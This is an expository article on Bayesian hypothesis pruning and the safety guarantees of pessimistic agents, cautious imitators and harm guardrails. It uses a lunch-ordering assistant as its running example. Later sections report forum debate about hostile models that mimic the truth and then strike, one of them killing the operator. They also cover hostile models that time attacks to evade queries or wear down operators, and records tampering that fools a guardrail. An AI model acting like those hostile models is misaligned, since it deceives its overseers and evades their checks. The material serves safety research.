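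Occam's window ignores the length of the list, so its guarantee weakens as the list grows. With C = 20 and only two hypotheses, "health" and "taste", it drops the truth with a probability of at most 1/20. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, the 1,023 rivals start with combined odds of 1,023 to 1 against the truth, so the same argument gives a bound far above 100%, which guarantees nothing.

Keeping a fixed number of hypotheses can be worse. An agent that kept the "top 100" of those 1,024 would have to break a tie among all of them before the first observation. It would discard 924, including the true one 90% of the time.

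A very low threshold doesn't slow the pruning of false hypotheses by much. A rival that starts level with the truth and differs from it as much as "taste" does from "health" takes about 22 lunches to fall to a probability of one in 100,000, compared with about nine for one in a hundred. The larger drawback comes at the start, when the agent has to score every hypothesis it can't yet safely drop.

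The safe threshold becomes extremely small when priors shrink with description length. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a list of computer programs, each with a prior proportional to 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. Every extra bit in the true program halves its prior, and so halves the safe threshold. If the true hypothesis needs 50 bits to describe the person's values and another 50 for the human model, its prior is roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and limiting the risk of discarding it to 1% requires a threshold of about one in 10³². No agent could score all the hypotheses that such a threshold might keep.

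The designer also has to know roughly the prior probability of the true hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues advise setting their cutoff a few orders of magnitude below that prior, but admit they have no general guidance on estimating it. The prior also depends on the choice of programming language, because a program that is short in one language can be long in another.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas avoid the estimate by comparing each hypothesis with its own prior. To keep the risk of discarding the truth to at most 1%, their rule removes a hypothesis when its posterior falls to one hundredth of its prior or lower. For example, a hypothesis with a prior of one in ten is removed when its posterior reaches one in a thousand. The 1% limit holds for any prior on the truth above zero. A bad prior can leave more hypotheses in the surviving set, but it doesn't make the set less reliable. On an infinite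 list, though, the rule can keep infinitely many hypotheses, because infinitely many may have predicted the data well so far.

Another rule needs almost no prior. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) reviews a 1970 method by the statistician Herbert Robbins, in which the learner predicts each observation using its best estimate from the earlier ones. The learner removes a hypothesis once these predictions have given the data more than 100 times the probability that the hypothesis gave them. The true hypothesis again has at most a 1% chance of being removed. But a learner that starts out knowing little predicts badly at first, so it keeps many hypotheses until its estimates improve.

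Evidence can also partly substitute for a good prior, because the guarantee can start from any moment, with the current posterior in place of the prior. After salad, salad, cake, salad, "health" is at 0.84, and by Kerridge's bound the chance that it will ever fall below 1% is at most 0.2%. After three opening cakes, the bound is 43%. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the learner observe for a while before it acts, to soften the effect of a small prior. A single observation nearly doubles the truth's probability if half the hypotheses confidently predict one thing and half another. Observing helps very little if the rivals disagree with the truth only one at a time, at widely separated moments.

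### The relative-threshold set

Bengio and colleagues state their main guarantee for the ranked rule from the imitation-learning paper. That rule compares each hypothesis's posterior with the running total of posteriors down the ranking. In this version, the agent still computes the full posterior and picks the plausible set again after each observation, so a hypothesis that drops out can come back.

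The plausible set is always finite, even if the list is infinite. Each hypothesis that passes the test makes up at least a fraction α of the running total, so adding it multiplies the total by at least 1/(1 − α). The total can't exceed 1, so only finitely many hypotheses can pass. If α is 0.01 and the leading hypothesis has a posterior of 0.5, at most 69 can pass. The set is never empty, because the leading hypothesis always passes.

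By Proposition 4.4, if α is less than δ times the truth's prior, the truth is always in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the truth's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, so it stays above α. Any hypothesis with a posterior of at least α passes the test, because the running total never exceeds 1. The same reasoning applies if the agent permanently deletes every hypothesis outside the set.

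The condition on α is easy to violate. On the list of 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, the one ranked *n*th contributes 1/*n* of the running total before any data arrive. With α at 0.01, exactly 100 hypotheses pass, so this rule has the same 90% chance of leaving out the truth as the "top 100" rule. Cohen and colleagues used a much smaller α in their toy example, 10⁻¹⁴ for a list of 531,441 models. If those models had equal priors, the chance of ever excluding the truth was at most about five in a billion.

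With such a small α, a learner that asks for help when its plausible hypotheses disagree may ask more often. Cohen and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much their imitator asks, but when α is small enough to be safe, the bound grows with roughly the fourth power of the inverse of the true hypothesis's prior probability. They call this a weakness and don't know whether a tighter bound exists.

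### When the truth wins and when it only survives

The floor keeps the true hypothesis from being eliminated, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will come to believe it. Belief requires evidence that keeps distinguishing the true hypothesis from its rivals. Proposition 3.1 of Bengio and colleagues covers observations that are independent draws from a single source. If no two hypotheses on the list are the same distribution, the true hypothesis's posterior tends to 1 with probability 1, so from some point on it always has the highest posterior. Statisticians call this convergence posterior consistency.

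The result comes from a 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob, which assumes that the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the prior. The posterior then converges on the truth unless the true hypothesis belongs to a group whose combined prior is zero. If the list can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a hypothesis with a positive prior can't belong to that group. If the list is uncountable, the true hypothesis may belong to it, and Bengio and colleagues call working out which truths a learner will find "a delicate problem".

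When the data come from the true hypothesis, its posterior probability also rises on average at every step. Hart and Rinott (2022) review this result in *Posterior Probabilities*. At the first lunch, the expected posterior of "health" rises from 0.5 to 0.63.

With two hypotheses on the list, the false one loses on average whatever the true one gains, but with three or more, the expected posterior of a false hypothesis close to the truth can rise for a while. Suppose the assistant adds a third hypothesis, that the user picks salad 70% of the time, and gives all three a prior of 1/3. If the user actually follows the 80% rule, the expected posterior of the 70% hypothesis rises from 0.33 to 0.36 after the first lunch, because both it and the true hypothesis take probability from "taste". Hart and Rinott show that the expected posterior of a false hypothesis can rise and fall many times, even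 with repeated coin tosses. A rising posterior is therefore weak evidence that a hypothesis is exactly right, even when the list includes the truth.

An agent's observations are rarely independent, since what it sees today depends on what happened yesterday. The floor still holds, because the likelihood ratio averages at most 1 after any history. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas apply this result to balls drawn from an urn without replacement, where each draw changes the odds for the next. In their example of 1,000 balls, 650 of them green, 61 draws were enough to conclude with 95% confidence that most were green. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) uses the same supermartingale for a learner that infers someone's goals and chooses its own questions.

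With dependent data, however, the truth's posterior may fall early and never recover. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two hypotheses that disagree only about the first observation. The truth gives one outcome a probability of δ, and the rival gives that same outcome a probability of 1. Both then predict fair coin flips. If δ is 2% and the truth has a prior of 1%, there is a 2% chance that the truth's posterior drops to about 0.0002 after the first observation and stays there forever. This is almost exactly the floor, so no stronger general guarantee is possible.

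A milder version could happen to the assistant. If the user chose cake at the first lunch and the canteen sold only salad from then on, the probability of "health" would stay at 0.22. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) proves the corresponding result for a general learning agent, whose posterior probability for the true hypothesis stays above some positive constant with probability 1. The constant can be very small, and it differs from run to run.

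### What the guarantee assumes

The floor requires that the true hypothesis be on the list with a prior above zero, and that the designer fix the prior and the threshold before seeing the data. The true hypothesis must also describe how observations reach the agent, including any filtering. For example, if the assistant recorded every cake but missed half the salads, a health-minded user's record would no longer follow the 80% rule. The decision to stop watching, however, can depend on the data in any way.

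Each hypothesis must also give one definite probability to each observation, with no free parameters. Sanborn and Hills stress this condition because psychologists often test hypotheses that have free parameters. Suppose "health" covered two equally likely kinds of user, who pick salad 70% and 90% of the time. It would still give salad an 80% probability at the first lunch. But for a user of the 70% kind, the average likelihood ratio of "taste" to "health" would be 0.7 × 0.3/0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7/0.2, or about 1.31, so the odds against "health" would rise on average.

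The designer can restore the guarantee by treating the two kinds as separate hypotheses, each with a prior of 0.25. A 2% risk then requires a threshold of 0.5% instead of 1%. This doesn't work for a continuous range of salad rates, because each exact rate has a prior of zero and therefore a floor of zero. The bound can fail in the same way when the truth is missing from the list, because the average ratio may then exceed 1 at every lunch.

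Finally, the agent has to compute its posteriors exactly. A particle filter with 100 particles can't represent a probability between 0 and 1%, so it can lose a hypothesis that a threshold of one in 100,000 would have kept. For a complicated model, the likelihoods may also be too hard to compute, and *SLICE* (2026) uses supermartingales to give similar guarantees for inference without likelihoods.

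Some of the same researchers have since moved to a guarantee that defines safety relative to the Bayesian posterior instead of the true source of the data (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*). They acknowledge that this posterior can be wrong because of a bad prior, too little data or misspecification, and their theorems do not establish whether it accounts for the hazards that matter.

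## Agents that act only on the plausible hypotheses

For some agents, pruning is part of the safety argument as well as a way to save computation. These agents take precautions against whatever the plausible hypotheses predict and ignore the other hypotheses. The plausible set therefore has to be large enough to include the true hypothesis but small enough that the agent can still act. Researchers have developed this idea for an agent that seeks reward, an agent that imitates a person, and a filter that blocks another agent's dangerous actions. The proofs for all three assume that the true hypothesis is among the agent's hypotheses, and they rely on its posterior probability staying above some floor.

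### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter's agent seeks reward in an environment it doesn't yet understand. The world models in its plausible set together cover a chosen share of the posterior. For each plan, the agent calculates the expected reward under every model in the set and takes the lowest. It then follows the plan whose lowest expected reward is highest.

Suppose the assistant orders lunch for the user and receives a reward that measures the user's satisfaction. Under "health", salad earns 1 and cake earns 0. Under "taste", cake earns 1 and salad earns 0.4. A mixed plate earns 0.7 under both hypotheses. After the sequence salad, salad, cake, salad, "health" has a posterior of 0.84, so an assistant that maximised its average reward would order salad and expect about 0.90. With 95% coverage, "taste" is still plausible and salad could earn as little as 0.4, so the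 pessimistic assistant orders the mixed plate. With 80% coverage, it would ignore "taste" and order salad.

Older pessimistic methods guarded against the worst possible outcome, and Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment in which this did more harm than good. Their agent is much less pessimistic because it considers only the worst case among plausible world models.

Pessimism still discourages the agent from trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors and estimates how much reward the mentor would collect if both were correct. If that estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate of its own reward by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case estimate is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Cohen and Hutter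 prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

Their safety result, the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem, covers any event in a class that the designers choose when they set up the list of world models. For each such event, the designers can choose a suitable level of coverage to make it as likely as they want that the agent will never be the first to cause it. The mentor may still cause it.

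This works because two hypotheses can agree about everything so far and disagree about an event that has never happened. Suppose a false hypothesis makes the same predictions as the true world model until the event occurs, then predicts no reward ever again. No observation before the event favours either hypothesis, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the prior. If the false hypothesis has a thousandth of the true one's prior probability and all other hypotheses have become negligible, it stays in the plausible set only if coverage is above about 99.9%. As long as it stays, an agent that plans for the worst case has a strong reason to avoid the event. With 95% coverage, the agent would drop the false hypothesis and lose that reason.

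The theorem applies to good unprecedented events as well as bad ones. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid every unprecedented disaster in the class would also avoid unprecedented successes, unless the mentor had caused them first. The required coverage also depends on the event, so designers can't calculate how pessimistic the agent must be to avoid a failure they can't describe. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is intractable as defined and hope that better approximations to Bayesian reasoning will carry over to it.

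### Asking when plausible models disagree

An imitator tries to act as a particular person, the demonstrator, would have acted, rather than to maximise a reward. Its hypotheses are models of the demonstrator's behaviour. Cohen and colleagues' imitator forms its plausible set with the ranked rule. The probability that it takes a given action is the lowest probability that any plausible model gives to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

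If the assistant imitated the user's lunch choices in this way while both hypotheses were plausible, it would order salad with probability 0.3 (from "taste") and cake with probability 0.2 (from "health"). It would ask the user the other half of the time. A health-minded user picks cake 20% of the time when asked, so this user would get cake at 30% of lunches (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2), compared with 20% if the user always chose.

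In general, if the truth is in the plausible set and the imitator asks with probability θ, any action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge. That factor is 1.5 here and could compound to about 58 over ten lunches, so a guarantee for the imitator's whole lifetime requires the probability of asking to fall toward zero.

Cohen and colleagues prove that it does, and that events sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. They make no assumptions about the environment, whereas earlier formal work on imitation assumed that it restarts. But a salesperson can't start over after offending a client, nor can an assistant after ordering something the user is allergic to.

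The probability of asking falls to zero in the weak sense that the average of its cube tends to zero. An agent that asked with probability 1/√*t* at lunch number *t* would satisfy this, but it would ask about 200 questions in the first 10,000 lunches and never stop asking. In practice the number of questions could be much lower. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, the agent specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and each client wants every feature to appear with a certain frequency. A client quits if the recommendations so far fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own.

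In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times. Clients needed a recommendation on about three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help on roughly 4% of requests. No client quit. The true demonstrator was on the imitator's list, and α was small enough that the imitator was very unlikely to discard it. If the lunch assistant discarded "health", it would order cake 70% of the time and never ask for help, because it would have no other hypothesis to compare with the remaining one.

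### Blocking actions that any plausible hypothesis calls harmful

The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues checks actions chosen by another agent. It selects plausible hypotheses with the same ranked rule as the imitator, calculates the probability that the proposed action causes harm under each one, and blocks the action if the highest probability is above a risk limit. Four of the paper's seven authors list an affiliation with LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded to develop AI that is safe by design.

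Suppose the lunch assistant proposes cake. One hypothesis, with a posterior of 3%, is that the user has a nut allergy that gives the cake a 50% chance of making them ill. The other hypotheses put that chance at 0.1%. The average over the posterior is about 1.6%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the cake if the limit on the chance of illness were 5%. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues blocks the cake when α is 1%, because the plausible set then includes the allergy hypothesis, but allows it when α is 5%, because the guardrail then drops that hypothesis.

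They prove that if α is small enough to keep the true hypothesis in the plausible set with probability at least 1 − δ, then with at least that probability the guardrail never underestimates the true risk of any action at any time. This is because the guardrail uses the highest risk given by any plausible hypothesis, which can't be lower than the risk given by the true one.

The paper also analyses a guardrail that doesn't prune hypotheses. The guardrail finds the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm, and uses that hypothesis's estimate of the probability of harm. In the lunch example, this is the allergy hypothesis, since 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015 is more than 0.97 × 0.001. If observations are independent draws from one source, this guardrail eventually stops underestimating the risk, but the theorem gives no limit on how many observations that takes. When the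 observations depend on each other, the corresponding bound is very loose, because it is the largest product divided by δ times the true hypothesis's prior. For a δ of 2% and a prior of 0.5, that means multiplying 0.015 by 100, which gives a bound of 150% on the probability of harm.

Even a correct limit on each action's risk allows a lot of harm over time. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a combined risk of about 93%.

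### The exploding slot machine

The guardrails were tested on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known list of ten features, each on or off, and a hidden list of the same length determines which features pay. An arm's average payout is the number of its features that pay, and each payout varies around that average with a standard deviation of one. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible hidden lists, and the agent starts by treating them as equally likely. It favours arms it expects to pay well.

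The machine explodes when a payout exceeds a limit, which the researchers set at about the average payout of the best arm in a typical game. Seeking higher rewards therefore makes the agent more likely to cause an explosion. The researchers intended this to resemble cases where what the user wants to maximise, such as profit, conflicts with safety. An episode lasts up to 25 pulls and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm. They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

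For comparison, the experiment included a guardrail that averaged over the posterior and a "cheating" one that used the true hypothesis. With the cheating guardrail, there were almost no explosions when the risk limit was low enough, but many when it was 10% per pull. With the averaging guardrail, there were no explosions at low limits and frequent ones at higher limits, and the agent generally earned less than with the cheating one.

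At very small α, the pruning guardrail was overcautious even when the risk limit was generous. Raising α increased the agent's reward at first, but at a 10% risk limit the reward eventually fell because the machine exploded before the agent could collect much. At middling values of α, the pruning guardrail performed much like the averaging one, and at some settings it led to more explosions and less reward. For this task, then, considering the worst plausible hypothesis had no clear advantage over a simple average, except at settings so strict that the agent could hardly act.

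The guarantee is useful only at strict settings, where α is very small. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, the guardrail avoids underestimating the risk with probability at least 1 − 1,024α. For 95% confidence, α must be below about 0.00005. At 0.001 or more, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

In another 10,000 episodes, the researchers let an agent pull arms at random, with blocking and explosions turned off, and compared the guardrail's estimates with the true risks. At the larger values of α, the guardrail overestimated the risk far more often than the theorem guaranteed. But for arms with a true 50% chance of exploding, it usually underestimated the risk when α was large. The good overall record came from the less dangerous arms, so checking only how often the estimate was high enough would miss the guardrail's usual failure on the arms that most needed blocking.

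This test was also easy in some respects, because the hidden list was always among the 1,024 hypotheses and the agent could calculate every posterior. Bengio and colleagues list meeting these two conditions among their unsolved problems, along with limiting how overcautious such a guardrail becomes. It can be overcautious because a simple hypothesis can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help rule out such hypotheses.

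### Harm that occurs and harm that is recorded

A guardrail learns about harm from records, so its harm signal could indicate either that harm has occurred or that harm has been recorded. These two hypotheses are very hard to tell apart because they otherwise make the same predictions. Bengio and colleagues note that while the recording process works, both fit the data equally well, so more ordinary evidence never changes the odds between them.

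If recording fails even once, the odds will probably shift toward the wrong hypothesis. Suppose the user reports illness to the lunch assistant through an app, and the two hypotheses start at even odds. One day a lunch makes the user ill while the app is down, so the log shows no illness. Under "harm occurred", that log entry had a probability of 1%, because a lunch like this one nearly always makes the user ill. Under "harm was recorded", it had a probability of 99%, because the app was down. The odds are now 99 to 1 against "harm occurred", and Occam's window with C = 20 would delete it. From then on, the assistant would treat a lunch as safe whenever the app was down.

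Even with the guarantee that the true hypothesis survives, the agent can discard the hypothesis its designers want it to keep. The log entries come from the recording process, so the hypothesis that describes the log is, strictly speaking, the true one.

Bengio and colleagues propose keeping both hypotheses. As α approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that both are in the plausible set at every moment before the first failure. If "harm occurred" also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail will block any action that one of the hypotheses predicts will cause tampering. The agent's actions then never cause the first instance of tampering, so neither hypothesis gains probability relative to the other. As in the precedent theorem, a hypothesis can keep the agent away from an event only if the agent hasn't pruned it before the event occurs.

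The guardrail protects only against failures that the agent would cause and that the hypothesis predicts. If the app crashes on its own, the guardrail has no action to block, and the crash still counts as evidence for the wrong hypothesis. A very small α would give "harm occurred" a better chance of surviving a few such crashes, but each crash would lower its posterior further.

### The cost in questions

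In February 2021, Michael Cohen posted the imitation paper on the AI Alignment Forum under the title *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment is the problem that a training process may select a model that has its own goals and behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave. The post received more than a hundred comments, many of them about whether the imitator would make too many queries.

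The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a hard case with *N* hypotheses about the demonstrator, only one of them true, and *N* decisions that could each be catastrophic. On all but one of the decisions, exactly one false hypothesis disagrees with the true one. On the remaining decision, all the false hypotheses make the same catastrophic prediction and only the true one disagrees. On every decision, the agent sees one hypothesis disagree with the rest and can't tell whether that hypothesis is the true one, so it has to ask the demonstrator every time.

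With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, the agent would need about 1,000 questions. Ten would be enough if each answer eliminated half the hypotheses. In Christiano's case, the number of questions grows in proportion to one over the truth's prior. That number would be impossibly large for a realistic model of a person. Cohen agreed, apart from a detail about symmetry, and added that the bound in the paper was even worse, but thought the case "pretty preposterous" as a description of the real world, since most false hypotheses would make wrong predictions early and often.

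Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied with the halving scheme that first drops every hypothesis with a prior below δ. The agent then asks only when neither prediction leads by more than ε, the assumed maximum combined prior of the hostile hypotheses. A larger lead would remain without the hostile hypotheses, so the agent can follow it safely. When the agent asks, support is split almost evenly, so the answer removes about half of the remaining prior. After roughly log₂(1/ε) questions, the surviving hypotheses hold little more than ε of the prior. Each later question removes at least one hypothesis with a prior of δ or more, so there can be only about ε/δ later questions.

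If ten of 1,000 equally likely hypotheses are hostile, this comes to about 17 questions instead of 1,000. In Christiano's hard case, all 999 false hypotheses are hostile, so ε/δ is 999 and the scheme saves no questions. The saving depends on how much prior probability the hostile hypotheses have compared with the true one.

Christiano accepted that Kosoy's argument settled the question for people who behave deterministically. For real people, whose behavior varies, Christiano expected the number of questions to grow with the square of ε/δ, because a hostile hypothesis could shift the probabilities slightly instead of making an outright false prediction. Cohen was also wary of assuming the argument extends easily to this case, because probabilities that shrink to zero can still add up to infinity.

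Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about how large the ratio is. Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is simpler than a hostile one, because the hostile one has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole. A short program can generate a longer one and run it, so a hostile model that generates the truth this way might be shorter than a direct description of the truth. For models a trillion bits long, Christiano would not be surprised if the honest one needed 100 extra bits. Those bits would add only a ten-billionth to its length but would make its prior 2¹⁰⁰ times smaller.

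Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when hostile models would act. Some moments offer more opportunity for harm than others, and Cohen expected many hostile models to act at the same ones, so a single question at such a moment would expose all the models acting then. Christiano answered that if a moment is so crowded that the agent is sure to ask, a competent hostile model would do better to act at a less crowded one. If there are a billion such models and the agent can ask only a billion questions, it should expect to lose about as much as it would from the billionth-best opportunity for harm. Cohen replied that the agent doesn't have to guess which moments are dangerous, because it asks whenever a plausible model disagrees with the others.

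 Nobody in the exchange proved anything about how such models would choose their moments.

### Hostile hypotheses that wait

Evan Hubinger raised a different worry in the same thread. Many hostile hypotheses might each have a larger prior than the true hypothesis. Their predictions could match its predictions perfectly until it was no longer in the plausible set, and then they could all make the same catastrophic prediction. The agent wouldn't ask, because no plausible hypothesis would predict anything different.

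Cohen answered that the agent never discards the true hypothesis if α is low enough, and soon discards it if α is too high. The arithmetic supports this. If a hypothesis always makes the same predictions as the truth, the odds between them stay fixed however much data arrives. If such hypotheses have a combined prior *R* times that of the truth, and all others have negligible weight, the truth holds 1/(*R* + 1) of the running total and passes the test if α is no larger than that.

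Koen Holtman gives an example with 10¹⁰ equally likely models of the demonstrator. They all predict the same actions until a moment when every false model predicts an action that kills the operator. With α at 10⁻⁴, the plausible set holds only 10⁴ models, so the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being included. If it is left out, the plausible models all agree and the agent kills the operator. With α at 10⁻¹¹, all 10¹⁰ models are plausible, and the agent asks for help because the true model disagrees with the rest.

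Cohen had said that the agent would drop wrong models once they made a mistake, and Holtman's example shows why this isn't enough. After the attack, the agent's models disagree about what to do next, so it asks the demonstrator, who is dead and does nothing. The agent then discards every model that predicted anything else, so it accurately imitates the dead demonstrator by doing nothing.

A low α works only if the operators keep it low. Cohen suggested that a hostile model might infer from the pattern of questions that α is too low for an attack to succeed. Its best remaining chance would be for the operators to get tired of answering and raise α. Operators who had answered a billion apparently pointless questions would have an obvious reason to raise it.

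### Training that keeps no list

Hubinger at first objected that the paper had assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah replied that the Bayesian updating represents the process that selects models, and that the selected models could still be hostile. Hubinger withdrew that objection but kept a narrower one about gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single set of weights to reduce errors, and it doesn't keep a list of alternative hypotheses and their probabilities. Hubinger compared its result to the single most probable hypothesis. If that hypothesis is hostile, the agent has no honest one to compare it with.

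Kosoy proposed getting several hypotheses by training many networks from different random starting points, or by adding noise to the training. Hubinger doubted that this would produce enough variety, citing evidence that networks from the same training process behave very similarly. Vlad Mikulik similarly suggested that all the top models might share the same errors. Cohen agreed that this could happen with neural networks and claimed to have solved the problem only in theory, for idealised Bayesian reasoning. Christiano added that running many hypotheses at once would multiply the computation needed for every decision.

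Bengio proposes training a neural network to estimate the posterior, so that it can generate plausible hypotheses on demand. More computation would then improve the estimate without more data. But the network may give almost no probability to a hypothesis that deserves a lot, which has the same effect as pruning it by mistake. Drawing more samples from the network won't reveal the error, because the missing hypothesis almost never comes up. Bengio suggests also drawing hypotheses from a second, more exploratory source and correcting the network whenever one of them fits the data better than the network's estimate implies.

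Bengio also suggests making sure that the network considers every theory in the scientific literature. Such theories would have fairly high priors, since a hypothesis could refer to a published theory instead of spelling it out. The AI would then miss only hypotheses that people had missed too. This would help more with chemistry than with the lunch assistant, because nobody has published a theory of what one user wants to eat.

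## What updating favours when every hypothesis is wrong

The safety proofs for pessimistic agents, imitators and guardrails assume that the true hypothesis is on the agent's list. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls this assumption "extremely unrealistic" for agents in the real world. The world is too complex to match any hypothesis an agent could evaluate, and an agent that is part of the world would also need a perfect model of itself. One commenter objected that a learner can sometimes identify a process it could never simulate, and someone replied that this rarely happens outside contrived examples.

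Suppose the lunch assistant's user chooses only by price, always picking the cheaper dish. Salad is cheaper on a random 60% of days. The "health" hypothesis, which predicts salad 80% of the time, and the "taste" hypothesis, which predicts it 30% of the time, are then both false, but Bayes' rule will still favour one of them.

### The closest hypothesis

Which one it favours depends on their KL divergences from the true source of the data. If P(*x*) is the true probability of an observation *x*, and *h*(*x*) is the probability that hypothesis *h* gives it, then

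KL divergence of *h* = sum over all *x* of P(*x*) × ln(P(*x*) ÷ *h*(*x*))

The result is zero if *h* matches the source exactly and positive otherwise. It is infinite if *h* gives zero probability to something that can happen. For the thrifty user,

"health": 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105

"taste": 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7) ≈ 0.192

"Health" is therefore the closest hypothesis. Its log-odds against "taste" rise by an average of 0.087 per lunch, which is the difference between the two divergences. By the law of large numbers, these gains eventually outweigh any run of lunches that favours "taste", and the posterior probability of "health" approaches 1. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes more than 50 lunches on average, compared with about nine for a user who follows the 80% rule.

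The assistant ends up almost certain that the user cares about health, when the user cares only about price. This does little harm while prices stay the same. If salad became the more expensive dish every day, the user would switch to cake, and the assistant would keep recommending salad until the user had chosen cake often enough to reverse the odds. If it had already pruned "taste", it would keep recommending salad no matter how often the user chose cake.

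Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed for the general case that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, however large that divergence is. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended this to lists on which a hypothesis can be a whole curve instead of a few numbers. Their conditions require enough prior probability near the closest hypothesis and limit how many distinguishable hypotheses the list can contain. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the first condition is not sufficient by itself.

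These results also assume that observations are independent draws from one source. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows what can happen when they are not, using a learner that considers every possible bias of a coin but assumes that flips are independent. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the learner's prediction settles at 50%, which is the best its hypotheses allow but misses the pattern. If the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the prediction never settles. At the end of each long run, the learner gives about two-thirds probability to the side that just came up, but every flip in the next run lands on the other side.

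"Closest" here means only having the highest average log-likelihood. Suppose a user picks salad 99% of the time and cake 1%, and the assistant has one hypothesis that gives cake a probability of one in a million and another that gives it 10%. The first is wrong by about one percentage point and the second by nine, but the second has the smaller KL divergence, 0.071 against 0.082. The first hypothesis predicts salad better, but it loses more log-likelihood on the rare cakes than it gains on the salads.

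### Misplaced confidence

Even if the posterior concentrates around the closest hypothesis, it can be too narrow. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews a 2012 theorem by Kleijn and van der Vaart about models with a fixed, finite number of unknown quantities. Under certain conditions, the posterior comes to resemble a bell curve centred on the closest hypothesis, but its width no longer matches how much the estimate would vary from one data set to another. A range with 95% posterior probability may therefore contain the closest hypothesis much less than 95% of the time.

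For example, suppose the assistant considers every salad rate from 0 to 1 and treats lunches as independent, but the user chooses a dish each Monday and eats it all week. Five lunches then carry only as much information as one. The posterior still centres on the user's long-run salad rate, but it is too narrow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. With plenty of data, the assistant's 95% range contains the true rate only about 62% of the time. Another year of lunches would make the range narrower but no more reliable. As Jewson points out, more data generally doesn't cure misspecification.

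### A tie between two wrong hypotheses

Suppose an agent watches a fair coin and considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time. The KL divergence from the true distribution to each is about 0.020, so neither is closer to the truth. Each head multiplies the odds of the 60% hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. With equal priors, the odds therefore depend only on the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails. A difference of 11 gives odds of 86 to 1 for the favoured hypothesis, and a difference of 12 gives 130 to 1, so an agent that discards hypotheses with a probability below 1% will discard one of these as soon as heads or tails leads by 12.

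The lead is a random walk that goes up or down by one with equal probability, so it is certain to reach 12 in one direction or the other. From a lead of *L*, the next flip makes the square of the lead either (*L* + 1)² or (*L* − 1)², which average *L*² + 1. The square therefore grows by an average of one per flip. The agent prunes when the square reaches 144, which takes 144 flips on average.

The surviving hypothesis then has a posterior of exactly 1, and chance alone determined which one survived. If the coin had landed heads 60% of the time, the same rule would have removed the correct hypothesis in fewer than 1% of runs.

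Without pruning, the belief would have swung back. A random walk of this kind always returns to zero eventually, and from a lead of 12 it has an even chance of doing so within about 320 flips. It would later reach a lead of 12 on the other side, making the agent just as confident of the opposite conclusion.

An agent that keeps both hypotheses can still be too confident in one of them. After 1,000 flips, there is a 73% chance that one has a posterior above 99%, and after 10,000 flips the chance is 91%. Berk gives an example in which the posterior never settles on just one of the closest hypotheses.

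In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) discuss a similar tie between hypotheses of 20% and 80% heads. They report that Yang called this the fair balance paradox in 2007 and suspected that it caused overconfident conclusions about evolutionary trees. They also consider a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, which makes the 80% hypothesis the closer one. After 50 flips, the 20% hypothesis is still level or ahead about 10% of the time. This would almost never happen if the coin landed heads 80% of the time.

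### Why the guarantee for a true hypothesis does not carry over

The true hypothesis rarely falls far because each observation multiplies a rival's odds against it by a ratio that averages at most 1. This need not hold for a hypothesis that is merely the closest. For the thrifty user, the average ratio of "taste" to "health" is

0.6 × 0.3/0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7/0.2 = 0.225 + 1.4 = 1.625

The odds against "health" therefore rise by an average of 62.5% per lunch, even though the log-odds move in its favour on average. A few runs with a lot of cake dominate the average odds but have much less effect on the average log-odds.

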